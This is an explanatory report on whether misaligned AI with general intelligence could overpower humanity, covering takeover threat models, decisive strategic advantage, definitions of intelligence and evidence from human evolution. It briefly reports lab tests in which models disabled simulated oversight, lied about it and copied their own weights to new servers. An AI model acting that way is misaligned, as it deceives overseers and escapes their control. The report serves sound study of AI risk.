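# Why AI with general intelligence might not be able to overpower humans

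## What is the argument that a more intelligent AI would overpower humanity?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. The early computing figures Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines slipping out of human control. Opinions on the danger still vary widely. In September 2026, the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had put it at 99.99%, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Computer scientist Yann LeCun said only that it was far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a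 number is making a wild guess.

A single probability of this kind rolls several questions into one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pulled them apart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Katja Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, set out the usual argument in three steps so that she could look for holes in it:

1. Superhuman AI systems will tend to pursue goals. Goal-directed systems are commercially useful, and training may produce them even where nobody intends it.
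2. Those goals will probably be bad for people. Nobody knows how to give a machine human values reliably, and a wide range of other goals would give it a reason to gather resources and control.
3. Such systems, in the numbers likely to exist, will be able to take control of the future from humans.

This report covers only the third step. Assuming the other two hold and someone has built capable, misaligned AI systems, would those systems overpower humanity? Misaligned systems are ones that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend.

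The steps depend slightly on one another. Grace points out that ruling the world would help with almost any goal, yet people with ordinary goals hardly ever try to do it, because the attempt takes so much effort and is so likely to fail. A misaligned system would face the same tradeoff. If takeover is hard, fewer systems have a reason to attempt it, so an answer to the third step also affects how dangerous the second is.

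### What the words mean

General intelligence is the ability to perform well across many kinds of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Grace uses "superhuman" to describe a system that is only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

Capability is what a system can do when it has the access and resources that a task needs. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition. A system might be capable of running an electrical grid but have no power over one, because nobody has connected it to one. It lacks the necessary affordances, which are the things an agent's position lets it do through its access, rights, money, legal standing and permissions.

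An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Tool AI answers questions or produces work on request, while a person sets the goal and decides what to do next. The takeover argument is about agents, though their main opponents may be people using tool AI.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or have a humanlike mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) add that the case does not need a unified notion of intelligence either. A system only needs to be very good at the tasks that help in gaining power, such as running a disinformation campaign or designing weapons. They suggest "supercapability" as a more apt label.

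### Two routes to control

Grace describes a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, AI quickly destroys or disables humanity through extraordinary skill at designing technology or at strategy. This could happen because some system becomes exceptionally intelligent, or because highly destructive ideas lie only slightly beyond those humans have found, so that a modest lead in intelligence would be enough to reach them.

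The usual explanation of how AI could reach exceptional intelligence is an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves AI. Bales and colleagues summarise the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument for it, one of the two most extended philosophical treatments of the idea. Suppose people build a human-level system by a method they can extend. Extending the method soon produces a system better than most humans. This system is better at designing AI than its makers, so it designs a better system, which then designs a better one again. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In symbols, C = a × I, where C is design capacity, I is intelligence and a is a positive constant.

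A made-up example shows how much an intelligence explosion depends on that thesis. If every round of redesign improves a system by 10%, ten rounds multiply its ability by about 2.6 and fifty rounds by about 117. If each round brings only half the percentage gain of the round before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never gets much past 21%, so a feedback loop need not produce an explosion. Grace objects more generally that technology has always helped to improve technology, and that someone who predicts doom from a feedback loop needs evidence that the loop is fast. Bales and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Multiplying intelligence by a constant makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts, as length does. If we can say only that one system is smarter than another, the thesis cannot be stated. They find neither the proponents nor the critics fully convincing. Even if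 an explosion did produce a superintelligence, proponents would still need to explain how it would gain control over armies, factories and governments.

On the slow route, AI systems acquire power and resources more easily than humans do on average, because they are more intelligent, and their share grows without any decisive moment until people no longer decide much. Humans may hand over some of this power voluntarily. Bales and colleagues give the example of militaries that let AI control drones because it does the job well. Grace thinks this argument is weaker if the earnings from AI labour go to the systems' owners, because the systems themselves would then accumulate much less.

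### Humans and other animals

Proponents often support the third step by comparing humans with other animals. They argue that humans decide what happens to other animals because humans are smarter, even though they are not the strongest or the fastest, and that something smarter than humans would have similar power over us. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and analyst who has written at length on AI risk, draws this parallel on the summary page *Cold Takes on AI*, where he warns that misaligned AI could run the world for its own ends, as humans, rather than other animals, do today. Proponents often add that human and ape brains differ rather little but produce enormously different results, so perhaps a small step beyond the human level would also have enormous results.

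This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on one species and the pattern does not hold across the rest of nature. Grace observes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them or have obviously more control over the environment. She also disputes the explanation of the human case, arguing that people owe much of their power to knowledge they share and accumulate, a claim to be tested against the evidence on human evolution. Some of the small differences between human brains and those of other apes may have helped mainly with communication, and there is no reason to expect AI developers to find an equally powerful improvement just as their systems pass the human level.

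People also have advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over the first humans. They build AI systems, decide what those systems can access, and can use AI-made tools against them. The comparison still shows that a large enough difference in ability, whatever its source, can leave one kind of creature wholly at another's mercy, but it provides very little evidence about what a slight difference would do.

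### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the modern argument, calls the lead an AI would need to overpower humanity a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a strategic superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically without anyone's consent. Such an actor could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

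An AI could be the best strategist in the world, or command more resources than any single country, and still not meet this standard if the others together could stop it. People who think the standard can be met usually combine two ideas, which Amadori and colleagues set out. The first is that once AI does most AI research, a small lead speeds up the leader's further progress, so rivals cannot catch up. The second is that the leader then uses its lead to develop weapons and defences that the others cannot counter, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, coordinated drone swarms, and automated industry that outproduces everyone else.

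Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three camps by their views on this prospect. The first expects a state or company to control the winning system and so dominate its rivals. The second expects nobody to control it, and humanity to die out or permanently lose its power to decide its future. The third expects AI to take over much or even nearly all human work, but denies that it will produce technology with which one actor could prevail over all others. The first two camps disagree about whether AI can be kept under control, but both believe that superior AI converts into overwhelming force. The third camp rejects that belief, which is the point where the third step of Grace's argument is most open to challenge.

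### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that "smarter AI would win" may mean any of three claims. The claims depend on such different assumptions that evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

**The boldest claim is that a single system slightly more capable than the best human would overpower humanity.** It is bold because the lead is so small. Grace thinks the outcome depends on the total cognitive labour of the AI systems. If together they are slightly more capable than John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician, they probably cannot take over the world.

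**A large population of such systems would win.** Software is easy to copy, so capable AI systems could multiply quickly and, if they cooperated, seize power that none could seize alone. This part of Karnofsky's case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) does not rely on superintelligence. He argues that something with human-like skills that sought to disempower humanity, and had a population about as large as ours, would be "a civilization-level problem". The argument depends on AI systems cooperating, which they might not do.

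**A vastly superhuman system would win.** Grace concedes something close to this, saying that AI systems together as capable as a million present-day human civilisations could probably take over. The dispute is then about whether and how quickly such a gap can arise, and whether people would have time to respond as it grows.

People often argue at cross purposes because they switch between these claims. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or no longer apply once the argument is changed slightly. That may be so, but the changed argument needs its own evidence, and an objection can refute the claim about one slightly superior system without refuting the claim about a million of them.

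Among those who doubt the argument, Grace holds that individual intelligence contributes less to power than it assumes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that the most powerful people alive are plainly not the most intelligent in the sense people mean when they imagine a superintelligence. On the other side, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could plausibly gain a decisive strategic advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Karnofsky thinks that sheer numbers of AIs could be enough to overpower humanity.

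The sides disagree less than a list of names suggests. Grace ends her essay by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

Much of the doubters' case concerns what stands between capability and power, and five more terms help describe it. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. A human-AI team is one or more people working with AI on a task, judged by their joint result. Such a team may be a fairer opponent for an AI agent than an unaided person. Headroom is the distance between human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Where there is little headroom, even a superintelligence cannot far outperform humans. Trust is willingness to give a system authority or access without checking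 each of its actions. Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to maintain and reproduce their hardware and energy supply without human labour.

### Where AI stands in 2026

The broadest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They concluded that current systems could not cause this. Agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but they failed at longer work and lost track of their progress. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and in at least one study a model copied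 what it had been told were its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for themselves.

That verdict describes the systems of 2025, because its evidence stops before December of that year. Bengio and colleagues also reported that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That pace alone would have more than doubled the half-hour figure by October 2026. In September Axios still reported general agreement that AI could not yet cause a doomsday, though it relied partly on the same February assessment. It also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". An argument against takeover that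 relied on the weakness of current systems would therefore soon be out of date.

Bengio and colleagues name two conditions for loss of control besides sufficient capability. The system must tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They break that opportunity down into how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources and channels the system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. People decide all three, at least at first.

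## What does "intelligence" mean here, and is it the same thing as power?

Whether a more intelligent system would overpower humanity depends a good deal on what "intelligent" means. Some definitions make the answer yes whatever the evidence, while others define intelligence as a set of mental skills, so that anyone predicting a takeover has to show how a system would turn those skills into control of money, machines and people. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings.

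### Three ways to define it

One influential definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, distilled more than 70 existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

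- **π** is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's goal is to collect reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
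- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's overall score, its "universal intelligence".

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, while one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent would have to master 128 environments of the second kind to gain as much as it gets from the first.

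The formula gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

The formula has serious problems as a measure. Nobody can compute K exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. K also depends on which idealised computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect that choice to matter little for reasonable machines, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any environment, one can choose a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet performance on those that take 100 or fewer determines nearly the whole score. This matters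 for takeover because a contest with the world's governments is a complex environment, so an agent's performance in it would hardly affect its score.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two students begin with the same knowledge and take the same lessons, the one who ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. A system could therefore be extremely capable, and a threat to an army, without being very intelligent by Chollet's definition.

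Psychologists usually mean something different by "intelligence". They give many people many different tests and look for patterns in the scores. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and from this psychologists infer a general factor, g. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a standard version of this work, by Kevin McGrew, as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

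The g factor describes how mental abilities vary together in humans. If a person is brilliant at mathematics, we can reasonably guess that she can also plan a trip and follow an argument. The same guess may not work for a machine. Deep Blue was excellent at chess but could do nothing else. Describing a future AI as having an IQ of 1,000 therefore applies a human scale to something that may lack the correlations the scale depends on.

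### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel's essay of May 2026 starts from a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence is, and he gave roughly Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent man alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin just behind him. Patel realized that he had defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin more intelligent than every scientist who ever lived. If intelligence is the ability to get what you want, then "the more intelligent side would win" is true by definition and gives no information about AI.

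Physicists are skilled at abstract reasoning but do not run the world, so intelligence in that sense is not the same thing as power. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with this kind of intelligence than with height, a guess that needs data to back it. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, whatever his skill as a strategist. Patel does not deny that a digital mind could have a politician's drives and talents, but he argues that companies train AI on valuable tasks such as coding, and success at those tasks is not strong evidence of an ability to gain power.

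Some people accept the first half of the dilemma. The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever lets you choose what happens despite active opposition. Building something more intelligent than all humans then means giving up control, and "there are no extra argument steps necessary". That is true, but it makes the argument's first step much harder, because nobody could call a system more intelligent than humanity, even one with a record of superhuman mathematics, until they had shown that it could beat humanity.

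The same essay also makes an argument that does not depend on the definition. It argues that small differences in reliability add up in competitive games. Its example is an imaginary team game with ratings up to 14,000, where each 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. A player at the top would have odds of 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1, against a typical player rated 2,000. A skill gap can be this decisive when the sides start level and play by the same rules, but real conflicts rarely start that way. Patel warns that games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading about power because their designers remove the advantages of wealth, numbers and legitimacy so that the better strategist wins.

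Patel's objection applies less to Legg and Hutter's formula than to their one-sentence summary, because the formula compares agents in the same environments, with the same actions available. If a physicist and a president faced identical situations, the presidency would give no advantage, because both would have it or neither would. Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person says yes, but unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who had missed the pattern might survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer, because it was the action most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

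We can therefore define intelligence by goals without making it identical to power, provided that everyone starts from the same position. But we can't then use the definition to predict who wins when positions differ. An AI running in a company's data centre starts without the courts, police and army that a state has. Even if we knew that the AI would do better than the state's leaders in their place, we wouldn't know whether it could get into their place.

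In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as prediction and steering, which falls between the two halves of Patel's dilemma. Prediction is working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering is finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. They say a superintelligence would be far better than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem, at least where there is substantial room to improve on human performance.

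Prediction is different from power. A forecaster can know where a hurricane will land without being able to stop it. Steering is closer to power, because it is judged by whether the agent reaches its goal, which depends on the agent's resources as well as its skill. The account avoids circularity if steering means finding the best route from the agent's current position. Yudkowsky and Soares then need a further claim, that a route to control would exist for a superintelligence from almost any starting point. People can use evidence to argue for or against that claim.

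### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a different accusation, against the argument for AI risk as a whole. It reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, these premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

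The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think both premises are true but use the word "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

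Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a soldier and a general. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They call this moving between frames. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was superhuman inside its frame but harmless because it could not leave that frame. If a vastly improved version worked out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it could not win if someone turned it off, it would have left the frame. Müller and Cannon argue that if it can think about banks and off switches, it ought to be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing people is wrong. They see no principled reason why it could have the dangerous thoughts but not the ethical ones.

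The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and says he can hardly think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. A superintelligence could think about ethics and ask whether it should change its goal, but it would have to judge the alternatives by its present goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Normally it would not, so the AI would keep its goal.

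Häggström then says that calling a thought "accessible" to a system might mean either that the system can consider it or that the system will conclude it is true. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but will reject it because it is false. A machine that measures utility only in games of Go may likewise consider the idea that "killing all humans has negative utility" and reject it.

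As he acknowledges, his reply assumes that a final goal can stay fixed in a very intelligent mind. That assumption fails if three contested claims are all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who discovers them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it. Even if it held, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom, for instance, considered a case in which morality requires filling the universe with as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

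Häggström's argument about goals is the stronger one. Even people can understand a moral rule without caring about it; a competent fraudster knows what honesty is. In laboratory tests reported by Bengio and colleagues, AI models disabled simulated oversight, so their reasoning went beyond the task they had been given, but this did not make them behave morally. Those were contained tests of systems far short of superintelligence, so they cannot settle what a much more intelligent system would do.

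Müller and Cannon are still right that superhuman skill inside one frame is not enough for a takeover. But neither side examines the second half of the first premise, that a superintelligence "would be out of human control", so both take for granted that intelligence leads to power. Müller and Cannon say they do not wish to challenge this half of the premise, and Häggström's support for it goes back to a remark by Turing in 1951.

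### Should we talk about power instead?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence, especially across species, is not well defined and does not lie on a single scale. They would rather talk about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", because they think it is the property that matters for AI's effects. Modern people, they point out, differ little from ancient people biologically but have vastly more power because of their knowledge and tools. They count AI among those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

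Power in this sense depends on more than capability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became ten times better at designing drugs would still need someone to run the clinical trials and a regulator to approve the results. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion focus on what would speed up, which is a good reason to look at steps like these that would not.

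The first of several objections in the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* is that a quality can have many dimensions and still allow comparisons. We can say that a person is smarter than a mouse without agreeing on a single scale. That seems right. Vagueness about whether a dolphin is smarter than a crow does not rule out a machine that outthinks us in nearly every respect.

The essay also objects that people invented powerful technology by using their intelligence. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but the people who have the ideas are often not the ones who gain the power. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. The essay adds that powerful people benefit from intelligence by hiring physicists, and that an AI could hire people too. It could if it had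 the necessary affordances, such as money and people willing to take the job, but the essay does not explain how an AI that people were trying to stop would acquire or keep them.

The most damaging objection is to the claim about people using AI. If the unit of comparison is always "human plus AI", every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human, and AI can never come out ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They put this down to human slowness and argue that in many other areas people are already close to the limit that chance allows. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies with protein structure prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40% until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had reached their own limit, but much better predictions were possible. This one case does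 not show how much room for improvement there is in diplomacy or war, but it does show that choosing the unit of comparison cannot settle the answer in advance. The comparison also assumes that the people have an AI that is on their side.

### Ability is uneven

AI systems have very uneven abilities, though most of these arguments are worded as if one number could describe an AI's intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to chart those abilities. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took ten broad abilities from the psychologists' hierarchy, adapted human tests for each, and made each ability worth 10 points out of 100. They then scored two of OpenAI's models.

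| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

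GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. In a person, that profile would indicate a serious neurological disorder. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should count as general intelligence, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects to averaging, because strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5 would get zero.

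The test leaves out much that matters for power, so a machine could score 100 without ever starting anything on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised economic know-how. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes autonomous agency, and does not make clear whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

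GPT-5 is more than a year old and OpenAI has since released newer models, so its total is out of date. But because AI's abilities are uneven, there may never be a moment when AI is "slightly more intelligent than the best human". By the time a system matches people in its weakest ability, it may be far ahead in the others. Doubters can say that one missing ability, such as keeping a plan going for months, might stop a takeover. Proponents can answer, in line with Bales and colleagues' idea of supercapability, that a low score in an ability like rhythm would not prevent one.

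A result from September 2026 shows how much a system's ability can also depend on its surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The same model scored 99.9% on a harness that preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them.

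The second harness made more difference than the amount of thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points above its best result on the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The original harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the later tests itself and also found a gap.

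There may be no single answer to which of the two scores shows Astra's real ability, because an AI model's memory, unlike a person's, depends partly on what developers build around it. In one respect this supports the doubters, since it is another way people decide what a system can do. But it also makes a weak test result poor evidence of safety, because changing the settings, without changing the model, was enough to raise a middling score to a nearly perfect one.

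On the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is roughly what Chollet means by efficient learning, although the comparison doesn't count Astra's enormous amount of training before the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and nobody in them can refuse to cooperate, change the rules or shut the player down.

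### What a definition can settle

Careful definitions can rule out some bad arguments about whether AI will take over. One concludes that it will by defining intelligence as the power to prevail. Others conclude that it won't by declaring that the concept of intelligence is incoherent or that people with AI tools count as one unit.

A definition of intelligence can't tell us how much superhuman skill is worth to an agent that starts with few affordances and faces opponents who have many. Someone could believe that superintelligence is possible, that it would have bad goals and that it would outperform every human in a fair contest, and still not know whether it could win from a position of disadvantage. It might talk its way into a better position, or invent something that made its initial disadvantage irrelevant. It might also find that good plans are of little use without anyone to carry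 them out. The relevant evidence is how minds, so far only human ones, have gained control over the world and over each other.

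## Did humans come to dominate because individuals were smarter?

Our species took most of its history to become dominant, and for much of that time it shared the world with relatives whose brains were just as big. The comparison with other animals attributes human dominance to individual brainpower. If that were the full explanation, our species should have pulled ahead soon after it appeared.

### A slow start

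*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and left Africa more than once, according to *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, a 2026 review of the archaeology. Some early migrants set out around 125,000 years ago, probably during wet periods, when extra rain in the Saharan and Arabian deserts opened what the University of Cambridge calls "green corridors" into Eurasia. Their fossils survive, but geneticists can find no trace of them in people living outside Africa today. Those people get most of their ancestry from a small population that left about 50,000 years ago, about five-sixths of the way through our species' history so far.

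Brainpower also doesn't easily explain what happened to the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. They lived in western Eurasia before the early migrants arrived and were still there after those migrants had disappeared. They died out around 40,000 years ago, after the later wave of humans had arrived and interbred with them. The two species therefore shared the region at least twice, with opposite outcomes that brain size doesn't explain. A large brain was not enough for the Neanderthals to survive, but this doesn't show that they were our intellectual equals. Brain size is a crude measure of ability, because two brains of the same volume can be organised differently.

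In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) studied where people lived within Africa to find out what had changed by the time of the lasting expansion. They collected 479 dated traces of human occupation from between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago and matched each one to a reconstruction of the climate and vegetation at that place and time. They compared two statistical models. In the fixed model, people always tolerated the same conditions, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the flexible model, the conditions they tolerated could also change. Recent sites survive better than old ones, so they ran the comparison on 100 random samples that evened out the dates. The flexible model fitted clearly better in 91 of them.

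From about 70,000 years ago, people moved into places they had rarely used before, first the forests of West and Central Africa and eventually the dry lands of the Sahara and the Sahel. So the people who left Africa about 50,000 years ago came from a species that could already live in very different habitats. The Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* points out that the way out was harder for them than for earlier migrants, and this adaptability may be why they succeeded.

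Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single widespread invention or a sudden rise in intelligence caused the expansion. Complex weapons and symbolic behaviour both appeared in Africa well before it, while the large cumulative changes in technology came after it. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told the science writer Carl Zimmer (2025) that they were seeing "a more connected species", with more movement of ideas between groups. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026) gives contact a similar role. It describes our species as a set of separate African populations that occasionally exchanged genes and culture, and reports that changes in their size and connections match major patterns in the archaeology of the past 200,000 years.

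The idea that better connections explain the dispersal is still a hypothesis. Hallett and colleagues measured where people lived, not how often they talked to their neighbours, and say that finding the cause will take more research. Technology may also have mattered more than they think. The 2026 review argues that a shift to very small stone tools marks the dispersal from Africa to Australia.

### What the explorers did not know

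In April 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King returned to their depot, starving and exhausted, after a journey across Australia. Their support party had gone, leaving only a few basic rations, according to The Dig Tree's *Surviving on Fish, Rats and Nardoo*. The local Yantruwanta people lived in the same country and made cakes from nardoo, a fern. The explorers copied the cakes but missed part of the recipe. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says nardoo is toxic unless it is soaked in water, and The Dig Tree adds that people have to eat it with protein to avoid a vitamin deficiency. Burke and Wills ate nardoo and slowly starved. King went to the Yantruwanta, who looked after him until a rescue party arrived that September.

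In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses lost explorers like these to explain cumulative culture. The average Yantruwanta cook need not have been cleverer than Wills, because she had learned a procedure that earlier generations had worked out and that three hungry men could not reinvent in time. King's case is almost an experiment, because he had the same brain in the same place before and after he got help. But the Yantruwanta gave him food and company as well as knowledge, so we can't isolate the effect of the knowledge.

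Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the idea more systematically by comparing two explanations of what makes humans different from other apes. The general intelligence hypothesis is that humans are better at every kind of thinking because their brains are about three times as big as other apes'. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans have special social skills for learning from others and exchanging knowledge. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*.

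The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks that involved the physical world, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. If the general intelligence hypothesis were right, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. In one social task, a piece of food was stuck inside a tube. Scientific American reported that the children watched the experimenter get it out and did the same, while the apes bit, scratched and pummelled the tube, mostly in vain.

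The comparison has limits. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and the children were toddlers, so the results show humans' early abilities, not how well adults think. The demonstrator was also human, which may have made the demonstrations easier for the children to follow. Even so, the children's early lead was in learning from others, the skill that cumulative culture depends on.

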